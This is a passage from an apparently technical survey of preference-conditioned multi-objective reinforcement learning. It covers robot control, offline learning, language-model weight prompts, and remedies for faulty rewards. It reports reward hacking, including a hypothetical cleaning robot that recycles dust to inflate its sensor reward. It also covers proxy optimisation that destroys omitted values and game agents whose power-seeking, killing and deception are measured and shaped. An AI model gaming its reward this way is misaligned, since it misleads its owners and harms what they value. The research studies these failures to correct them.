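AMOR, the system built by Alegre and colleagues, has seven weights and a much broader task. At every step its policy receives the character's state, the weights and a description of the motion to imitate, which consists of the current frame of a motion-capture recording and a compressed summary of the frames around it. Six objectives reward accurate tracking of different things, such as the leg joints or the velocities, and the seventh rewards smoothness. Every objective also contains the same constant bonus $c$ for not falling. Because the weights sum to 1, the bonus counts in full at any setting:

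$$\sum_i w_i (r_i + c) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r} + c$$

To check that the weights work, Alegre and colleagues ran the simulated humanoid for 32,768 episodes at each of three smoothness weights. The whole distribution of smoothness rewards moved up as the weight rose, and the humanoid's motion in a dance became smoother but less accurate. They published this test only for smoothness.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

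With equal weights, a two-legged robot performing a dance jittered much more than its simulated copy. When Alegre and colleagues raised the smoothness weight, the jitter fell and the joint movements came closer to those in the simulator. The weight still worked in the intended direction on hardware, but the robot needed a different setting from the simulator. This is a strong practical argument for adjustable weights, because designers cannot calculate in advance how inaccurate a simulator is.

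The physical tests of *PCHC* covered only the two extreme settings. With all the weight on saving energy, the G1 stood up with little effort but lost its balance when pushed. With all the weight on resisting pushes, it withstood the same push but used more effort. Walking also differed as expected. Because no intermediate settings were tested, it is unclear whether a weight of 0.5 produces intermediate behaviour on the real robot. The paper also gives no numbers for these tests, so they can't establish how much of the simulated response carries over.

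### Unfamiliar environments

A trained agent may also face conditions that change the trade-offs between its objectives. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) tested eight algorithms in six kinds of environment, varying conditions such as gravity, friction and layout. They drew new conditions for every training episode. They scored each agent by dividing the hypervolume of its front by that of the best known front for the same conditions, so 1 is ideal. The best algorithm scored 0.66 at landing a spacecraft, 0.56 with a one-legged hopper, 0.41 with a humanoid, 0.37 in a maze with lava, 0.28 with a running "cheetah" and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros.

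Most of the test conditions lay within the training range, at its edges. The exception was one Mario level that the researchers held out of training, although its visual features all appeared in other levels. The agents scored close to zero on it, but they had hardly learned the levels they trained on, so the result is weak evidence about whether skills transfer to new levels.

Hypervolume also can't distinguish an agent that ignores its preference vector from one that follows it but performs poorly. The routes agents took in the maze are more informative. At three different weightings of time against lava, an agent trained only on that layout took the best routes, while the agent trained on many layouts moved more or less at random.

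Teoh and colleagues suggest several causes. One is that many algorithms keep an archive of their best policies and discard any that another policy dominates. Suppose the delivery robot's Cruise policy earns (7, 6) in a dry building, and a careful policy earns (4, 4) on an icy loading ramp, where no policy does better. An archive that compares the raw returns discards the careful policy. The agent also can't observe conditions such as friction directly, so it has to infer them from its recent observations and actions.

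The researchers also looked for the weights that made one multi-objective agent score highest on the hopper's usual fixed reward, which is mostly for forward speed.

| Conditions | Weight on forward speed | Weight on torso height | Weight on low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Slippery floor | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Slippery floor, uneven body masses, loose joints | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

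A robot on a slippery floor has to stay upright to travel far, so its owner must ask for less speed to get more distance. Weights that work in one building therefore may not work in the next. An ordinary agent rewarded for distance learned one gait for all conditions and failed in the hard ones, and several multi-objective agents beat it by large margins. However, the comparison uses the best weights, chosen after seeing the results, whereas an owner would first have to find them.

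Steering carried over much better in a house-search task. For *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), Hwang, Weihs and colleagues trained a simulated robot to find objects in 10,000 houses and tested it in 67 others. They raised one of the five objective weights at a time to four times each of the others. Each objective's reward was highest when its own weight was raised, although in one case another setting tied it. Task success also changed, from 60% at equal weights to 50% with safety raised and 68% with exploration of the house raised.

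These findings are compatible. An agent can respond in the right direction to a change in preferences and still fall far short of the best possible front. The environments also differ, since 10,000 houses offer far more variety than the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros.

### Weightings that the data barely covers

Most preference-conditioned agents practise under randomly drawn weights. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much steering is possible if the agent only ever acts on one objective. The procedure has three steps:

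1. The agent acts under its main reward and stores each step with the separate components of that reward.
2. For each stored step, the algorithm uses the main reward half the time. Otherwise it draws a variant, for example by multiplying each coefficient by a number between ¼ and 4.
3. It recalculates the reward for that variant and updates the policy and the Q-function, with the variant as an input to both.

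If the delivery robot stored a step that earned 4 for speed and −3 for energy saving, the step's weighted reward is 0.5 at equal weights and −1.6 at (0.2, 0.8). The robot can therefore learn from the same step under each weighting. PPO can't reuse stored steps this way because it needs fresh data from the policy it is updating.

The agents were tested on alternative objectives without further training: different speeds for a simulated cheetah, different heights for a hopper and different levels of effort for a humanoid. Their average performance was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent, which can't adjust to a new objective and so was scored on its usual behaviour. Performance fell as the objectives moved further from the main one, as one would expect if the stored experience contains few relevant steps. A version that also explored under the alternative objectives did somewhat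 better on them, but it used three times as many steps and did worse on the main objective.

Learning from extra rewards also improved performance on the main task, by around 10% over 23 tasks. Alegre and colleagues found a decline instead, and the results likely differ because Nauman and colleagues never spend practice time on other objectives. The gain disappeared with a small network of 0.3 million parameters. Surprisingly, the variants whose gradients conflicted most often with the main reward's tended to improve the main task most (a correlation of 0.51 over 48 pairs of tasks and rewards). This counts somewhat against the view that conflicting gradients are what ruins preference-conditioned training.

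Offline learning, where the agent trains on existing recordings and never acts, depends even more on coverage. These methods usually include a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because value estimates for unrecorded actions are unreliable. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how this term can remove the effect of preferences. They trained one policy for weights of (1, 0) and another for (0, 1) on recordings made under many weightings. The two policies had nearly the same returns, and both did worse than the recorded behaviour. Both were copying the same mixture of behaviours, rather than ignoring a preference input, since each policy had only one weighting to learn.

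To fix this, they train each weighting only on recordings that suit it. If the recordings don't include the original weights, they estimate them by dividing each recording's returns by their sum. A Sprint delivery, with returns of (9, 2), gets (0.82, 0.18), and a Crawl delivery, with (3, 8), gets (0.27, 0.73). This works for the delivery robot but would give misleading weights if one objective's returns were much larger. They also used more flexible models of the recorded behaviour. With both changes, even recordings made under one fixed weighting could produce a broad front. On one cheetah dataset, the hypervolume rose from 12.1 million for the recordings to 32.5 million for the learned policy.

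In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed whole regions of weights from the recordings. An earlier method then left gaps in its front, where its behaviour didn't match the requested weights. Their method generates a plan of future states from the weights, and a second network learns how plans change with the weights. For a missing weighting, the method starts from the plan for a covered one and shifts it in the learned direction. They report that this fills gaps and extends the front. This relies on similar weights leading to similar behaviour, which is a reasonable assumption on a smooth front but wrong wherever a perfect agent would jump from one policy to another.

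### Weights that change during operation

Training usually holds the preference weights fixed for a whole episode, so the policy learns to act as if they will never change. A delivery robot moving at full speed, for example, does not learn to leave room for a gentle stop that its owner will request ten seconds later. Changing the weights mid-episode has nevertheless worked in the published demonstrations. The Tetris agent adapted after a short lag, and a simulated *PCHC* humanoid switched from one extreme weighting to the other mid-task without falling.

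The double pirouette on AMOR's physical robot required changing the weights during the motion. The robot needed a high velocity weight at the start to build up enough spin, and a higher smoothness weight towards the end to come out of the turn cleanly. An existing controller with fixed weights could not perform the motion.

Choosing such weights by hand for every motion is slow, so Alegre and colleagues also trained a second policy to do it:

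1. They froze AMOR's policy, so that only its weights could change.
2. At every time step, the high-level policy reads the character's state and the motion to imitate, and outputs seven weights that sum to 1.
3. Another network, the discriminator, tries to tell the simulated motion from real recordings. The high-level policy earns more reward the more real the motion looks.
4. Ordinary PPO trains the high-level policy on that reward.

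Over 80,000 simulated 30-second episodes, the average error in the joint angles was 9.55 degrees with the chosen weights and 10.02 degrees with equal weights, an improvement of about 5%. This shows that AMOR's policy still works when the weights change many times a second, although it was not trained with such changes. It is weaker evidence that the changes are useful, because equal weights are a weak baseline and a well-chosen fixed weighting might do as well.

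Training AMOR's own policy directly on the discriminator's reward failed because its behaviour collapsed. The two-level design also lets a user see and edit the chosen weights. A high velocity weight does not necessarily mean fast movement, because the objective rewards matching the recorded velocity. The weight rose at the start of a spin, but also when the character was meant to stand still. However, the design again relies on a single learned reward, which the high-level policy could exploit, though only through behaviour that AMOR can already produce.

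### Weights that people can't name

A person who wants a robot not to wake a sleeping child may not know whether to set the safety weight to 0.5 or 0.7. Hwang and colleagues tried three ways of working out the weights for their house-searching robot without changing its policy.

The user can demonstrate the behaviour. The algorithm then searches for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions $a_t$ in the same states $s_t$, by minimising

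$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{w})$$

The search has to find only five numbers, so one demonstration can be enough. It would work even with an agent that reversed its weights, because the search is for matching behaviour, whatever the weights are supposed to mean. It would fail with an agent that ignored its weights, since all weights would then fit equally well.

The user can instead compare recorded runs. The standard model for this puts the probability of preferring a run with returns $\mathbf{r}_1$ over one with returns $\mathbf{r}_2$ at

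$$\frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_1}}{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_1} + e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_2}}$$

and the algorithm picks the weights that best explain the user's answers. Hwang and colleagues also showed runs in groups, with one weighting per group, which makes the difference easier to see. The third option is to describe the wish in words and have ChatGPT turn it into weights.

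They used cosine similarity to compare the inferred weights with weights that experts had chosen. For each method, they also showed five people pairs of runs made with its weights for different situations and asked which run suited a given situation better. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Input from the user | Similarity to the experts' weights | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
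| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One instruction in words | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Group comparisons did best on both measures. As a baseline for the similarity figures, equal weights across five objectives have a similarity of at least 0.45 to any expert vector, and 0.63 to one split evenly between two objectives. ChatGPT's 0.614 may therefore be no better than using equal weights without asking the user, and 50 single comparisons scored even lower. Yet ChatGPT's weights had a higher win rate than those from a demonstration, which were closer to the experts'. Either closeness to an expert's weights poorly predicts what people like, or five participants are too few to tell.

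All three methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed and take the form of a weighted sum. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to agents trained offline, and infer both the preferences and any safety limits from a few demonstrations.

### Weights in a language model's prompt

He and colleagues put the reward weights at the start of the language model's prompt, with each reward's label followed by its weight. Training penalises the model when its average rewards stray too far from these weights. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eleven weightings, in steps of 0.1, for two pairs of objectives: humour against helpfulness, and harmlessness against helpfulness.

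They compared it with three alternatives. RiC puts target rewards in the prompt and learns by imitation. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and blends their parameters. MORLHF trains a separate model for each weighting. In the table, "order" is a version of Kendall's correlation between weights and results, and "spread" is the average distance between the reward vectors for different weightings.

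| Method | Weightings tested | Order, humour | Order, harmlessness | Spread, humour | Spread, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.439 | 1.600 |
| RiC | 11 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.260 | 1.363 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.005 | 1.015 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.057 | 1.110 |

He and colleagues conclude that their method is significantly more controllable than all the others, but the results on order alone don't support so strong a claim. Rewarded Soups matches it for humour and scores 0.96 for harmlessness, which means about one pair in 55 is in the wrong order. Their method has clearer advantages in spread, which is roughly 40 to 60% larger than with Rewarded Soups, and in the rewards themselves. For humour and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.2, and no alternative exceeded 6.8.

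The order score is also more lenient than a separate correlation for each objective, because it ranks results by the angle of the reward vector, which reflects the balance between the two rewards. If a higher weight on humour lowered the humour reward from 2 to 1.9 and the other reward from 6 to 5, the balance would still shift towards humour, and the change would count as correct.

The penalty is meant to make the rewards closely match the weights. If each reward vector equalled its weight vector, the average distance between the eleven results would be about 0.57, but the reported spreads are more than twice that. Unless the evaluation used a different scale from training, the model follows the order of the weights but not their values. This matters little for most users, because proportionality was the least convincing requirement for a controllable agent.

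The model also responded sensibly to four random sets of weights that it had not trained on, though these all lay between ones it had seen, because training included both extremes. Reward models scored every response, so a reply that such a model wrongly rates as funny counts as good control. He and colleagues suggest adding a small module that translates ordinary requests into weights. That translation could be unreliable, because with the house-searching robot, the similarity between ChatGPT's weights and the experts' ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 depending on the prompt.

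## What changing the weights can and cannot correct

When a preference-conditioned agent exploits its reward, the user can correct it by changing the weights instead of retraining it, but only under four conditions. The fault must lie in the trade-off between objectives, the user must notice it, some weighting must give acceptable behaviour, and the agent must follow that weighting. The last two conditions can fail even when the reward is sound. No weighting selects a policy like Stroll, which lies in a dent in the front, and changing the weight on towers barely affected the battle arena agent's behaviour. The first two conditions depend on what the reward measures.

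### Three faults in a cleaning robot

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner takes weights for speed and cleaning. Its cleaning reward comes from a sensor that counts the dust entering the intake. The table lists hypothetical policies, and the robot trains only on the speed and sensor columns.

| Policy | Speed | Sensor reward | Dirt really removed | Breakages per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
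| Steady | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Careful | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Thorough | 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Recycle | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

Leaving Recycle aside for now, suppose the factory setting puts a weight of 0.8 on speed, so the robot rushes and leaves the carpets dirty. The owner can correct this in seconds by setting equal weights, because Steady then scores 6.5 and Rush 6.0.

A wrong trade-off can still do a lot of harm before anyone corrects it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that reward everything people care about but trade those things off at the wrong rates. It proves that such a proxy can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst point on the Pareto front. For an owner whose real weights are 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for cleaning, that point is Rush, worth 4.2, while Thorough is worth 7.6. The proof shows only that such proxies exist, and some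 of them aren't weighted sums. But a wrong trade-off is the kind of error that a preference vector can correct, as long as the agent has learned the better policy.

Another possible policy, Recycle, sucks up dust, tips it out and sucks it up again. With Recycle available, a perfectly trained robot picks Rush at speed weights above 7/12 and Recycle at lower ones. It never picks Steady, Careful or Thorough, the three policies that clean well. Lowering the weight on cleaning stops the recycling only by making the robot rush again, and the recycling returns as soon as the owner raises that weight to get cleaner floors. A third weight, on energy saving, could make Thorough the better choice, but only because recycling dust happens to use battery power.

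The third fault is that the reward has no term for breakages. Careful breaks nothing, but it is slower than Steady and earns the same cleaning reward, so no weighting makes it the best policy. If Recycle is unavailable, the owner can reduce breakages by choosing weights that lead to Thorough, which happens to bump into fewer things because it moves slowly. Thorough scores 4 points lower than Steady on speed, while Careful scores only 1 point lower.

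### Obedience in terms of the wrong reward

Controllability tests would not reveal the second fault. The definition by de las Heras Molins and colleagues compares the weights with the agent's returns, which come from the same reward terms that trained it. A sweep of the cleaning robot, with Recycle available, would give these results:

| Weight on cleaning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
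| Sensor reward | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dirt really removed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot is highly controllable as measured by its own sensor reward. Spearman's correlation between the weight and that reward is 0.87, below 1 only because of the plateaus, and Self-PRR, the average slope, is 8.75. For the dirt actually removed, the correlation is −0.87 and the average slope is −2.5, so raising the weight generally makes the robot remove less dirt, the opposite of what its owner asks for.

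To find this out, an evaluator has to measure the behaviour without using the reward, for instance by weighing the dust bin and inspecting the floor after each test run. If raising the weight increases the reward but doesn't improve the independent measurement, the reward term is faulty. Counting breakages in the same runs could also reveal the third fault. These measurements don't have to be quick or cheap, because they cover a few dozen test runs instead of millions of training steps. They don't have to be perfect either, since the robot has never trained to score well on them. *PCHC* comes close to this standard with tests that measure joules and count falls.

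Adjustable weights make such faults easier to find. A robot trained only at a speed weight of 0.8 would rush, and its faulty sensor might go unnoticed for years. If someone raises the weight on cleaning and then checks the floor, the problem shows up in one run.

### What happens to things the reward omits

Breakages are a case of a more general problem, which *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically. The paper describes each state $s$ of the world by $L$ attributes that a person values, such as clean floors and intact ornaments. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and does not depend on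 the rest.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that it is rewarded for.

To prove that the person ends up worse off, the second theorem adds a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually lowers the person's utility to any chosen level or below.

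Both theorems still apply when the weights change. Any set of positive weights on the same $J$ attributes gives another proxy that omits the other attributes, and setting a weight to zero makes the robot ignore one more.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects to the second theorem with a two-attribute example. Let $x$ measure clean floors and $y$ intact ornaments, both at least 0, with utility $x + y$ and the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A robot that maximises $x$ ends at about (4.25, 0). Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the home started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2), even though every ornament is broken. The example satisfies compactness, so compactness alone doesn't guarantee harm. Neth also points out that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

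Neth's replacement condition is easier to check. Some omitted attribute must start above its minimum, and every possible state in which it reaches the minimum must be worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy for long enough then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. For example, the condition holds if an owner would rather keep the ornaments and the dust than have a dust-free floor and broken ornaments.

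All these results describe the end point of optimisation, and a trained policy usually stops well short of it. They also assume that preserving an omitted attribute always uses up resources. Avoiding ornaments slows the cleaning robot, but a robot in a room without ornaments gains nothing by damaging the walls.

### Updating the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask what changes if the person can give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain on the proxy. The prospects are better with an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. The person then works out each attribute's sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it:

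$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

If the proxy contains the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, improving the proxy also improves the person's utility, as long as the state doesn't move too far. The person then recalculates the sensitivities and chooses a new set of attributes. These updates guarantee improvement until the top $J+1$ sensitivities are equal, if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't prevent the updates. If each proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, a robot that can also hold every omitted attribute constant will eventually reach the best possible state.

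Changing the weights can correct an agent's behavior only for attributes already in the preference vector. If the cleaning robot had trained with breakages as a third objective, its owner could leave that weight at zero until an ornament broke and then raise it. Without that objective, correcting the behavior requires changing the reward itself.

Neth doubts that people could follow the full procedure, because it requires them to measure every attribute and its effect on utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests that they stop optimising when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but it doesn't guarantee progress.

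### Repairing the reward from feedback

When the reward is at fault, one option is to keep the formula and learn a correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this in a repeated cycle:

1. PPO trains a policy on the current reward.
2. A person compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, which need not be good.
3. A neural network $g$ learns a correction from the comparisons, and the new reward is $\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$.

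The correction stays close to zero on runs that the original formula already ranks correctly. Where the formula's ranking differs from the person's, the method tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better run's. This suits exploits, which usually earn too much reward.

Three of the four test problems resemble the cleaning robot's faults. In a small grid world, visiting a sprinkler makes tomatoes look watered when they aren't. In a pandemic policy problem, the reward omits the political damage from lockdowns, and in an insulin treatment problem, it puts financial cost ahead of the patient's health. In the fourth, self-driving cars keep the average speed on a motorway high by blocking the slip road.

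The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy on all four problems. After the first round of comparisons, no rival method did significantly better than the repair method, and on every problem except traffic, the repair method significantly beat each rival in at least one round. On the insulin problem, however, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the policy could still exploit flaws in that reward.

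A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some noise, so the experiments don't test whether people would notice the faults. Someone who judged the cleaning robot by its dust count would prefer Recycle, and a correction based on that preference would make the robot's behavior worse.

Each repair requires training the policy further, but in a preference-conditioned agent, a designer could correct the cleaning reward alone. After one more training run, changing the weights should again trade speed against real cleaning. This is a conjecture, because the published experiments all used a single reward.

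### Overriding the agent's choices at run time

Another option leaves the agent as it is and changes the probabilities of its actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested this on ten text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels each available choice for harms such as killing and deception. They trained one agent per game to score points. Separate classifiers, trained on other games, estimated how likely each choice was to involve a given harm. The final policy blends the two:

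$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\, P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

In the table, points are a percentage of those available. Harm scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. For the shaped agents, each of the last two columns shows the result when the classifier targeted the harm in that column. The "conscience" agent comes from an earlier alternative method that penalises harmful choices during training.

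| Agent | Points | All violations | Power-seeking | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 162 | 142 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 101 | 79 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Shaping clearly reduces harm, but at a high price. With α at 0.5, the agent loses almost half its points and commits about as many violations as a random one. With α at 1, the trained agent no longer has any influence, and the points fall to the random level. Training with a conscience kept 93% of the points and reduced violations almost as much as shaping at 0.5. Retraining was therefore the better bargain overall, though shaping did better against a single targeted harm such as deception. (The paper's conclusion credits α = 1 with reductions of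 62 points in violations and 67.3 in power-seeking, but those figures belong to α = 0.5.)

These violation counts are an independent measurement because they come from the benchmark's labels rather than the classifiers' estimates. They also show how much the classifiers miss. An agent steered by the labels reduced killing to 30 and unfairness to 23, compared with 50 and 90 for one steered by the classifiers at α = 1.

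For the cleaning robot, a classifier that recognises risky movements could act like a new weight on breakages, without retraining the robot's policy. Someone would still have to train the classifier on labelled examples. It would also evaluate one action at a time, so it could stop the robot from squeezing past a vase but couldn't plan a better route. Leakage is a problem here too. In the games, killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because deceiving someone was often the milder alternative to killing them. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method in reverse, to undo much of the effect of training with a conscience.

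### Adding objectives in people's own words

Designers can't list every objective in advance, but people who watch a robot often notice what is missing. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name the objectives themselves. An annotator watches two runs, types in any qualities that matter, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and picks the better run for each quality. When a robot had to move toast onto a plate, 295 pairs of runs produced 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Hygiene became an issue because the robot sometimes used its gripper instead of the spatula.

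A single reward model learns to score a run on any quality described in words. The policy then learns to imitate recorded runs, taking as input a fixed list of qualities and the run's score on each. After training, the user sets a high or low target score for each quality instead of a weight. A target far outside the range of recorded scores may not work.

On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method outperformed the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. Changing the requested scores after training also redirected the policy. In a simulated task, the same network could place a nut quickly on either of two pegs, even though all the recordings for one peg were slow.

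An owner who saw a broken vase could add "doesn't break things" to such a system by training it further, since the policy accepts only the qualities already on its list. The recordings must include some runs that avoid breakages. The learned reward is still a proxy, which a policy could exploit.

### Steering towards behaviour the agent has never shown

Sometimes the desired behaviour is missing from everything the agent does. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, move a robot towards such behaviour in stages. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and the user picks the best ones. The network then trains in two modes, one on the preferred attempts and the other on all successful attempts so far. To choose a movement $v$, the robot exaggerates the difference between the modes:

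$$v = v_{\text{all}} + 5\,(v_{\text{preferred}} - v_{\text{all}})$$

If the ordinary mode would raise the gripper by 1 centimetre and the preferred mode by 1.2, the robot raises it by 2. The next batch therefore contains higher lifts for the user to choose from.

On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 attempts increased the height to which the robot lifted a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. In a separate experiment, five rounds of 30 attempts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate mostly stayed above 90%. Results in simulation were less reliable. Success fell by 20 to 30% under aggressive steering, and it fell to about 30% in one task where the initial policy hardly varied its movements. A controlled test supports the view that low variation reduces success. Starting from a varied policy, the robot reached about 24 centimetres with over 85% success, compared with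 20 centimetres and about 50% from a more uniform one.

In the main simulated experiments, each round updated 467 million parameters, about 14% of the network, over 3,000 training steps. This is still retraining, and a user with a different preference has to start a new series of rounds.

Of the remedies for a faulty reward or a missing objective, only run-time shaping leaves the agent's own network unchanged:

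| Remedy | What has to train | Does the agent's network change? | What people provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Nothing | No | A new preference vector |
| Reward repair | The correction and the policy, every round | Yes | Comparisons with a reference policy |
| Run-time shaping | A classifier for each harm | No | Labelled examples of the harm |
| Free-text objectives | The reward model and the policy | Yes | Named qualities and comparisons on each |
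| PrefPI | Part of the policy, every round | Yes | A choice of the best attempts |
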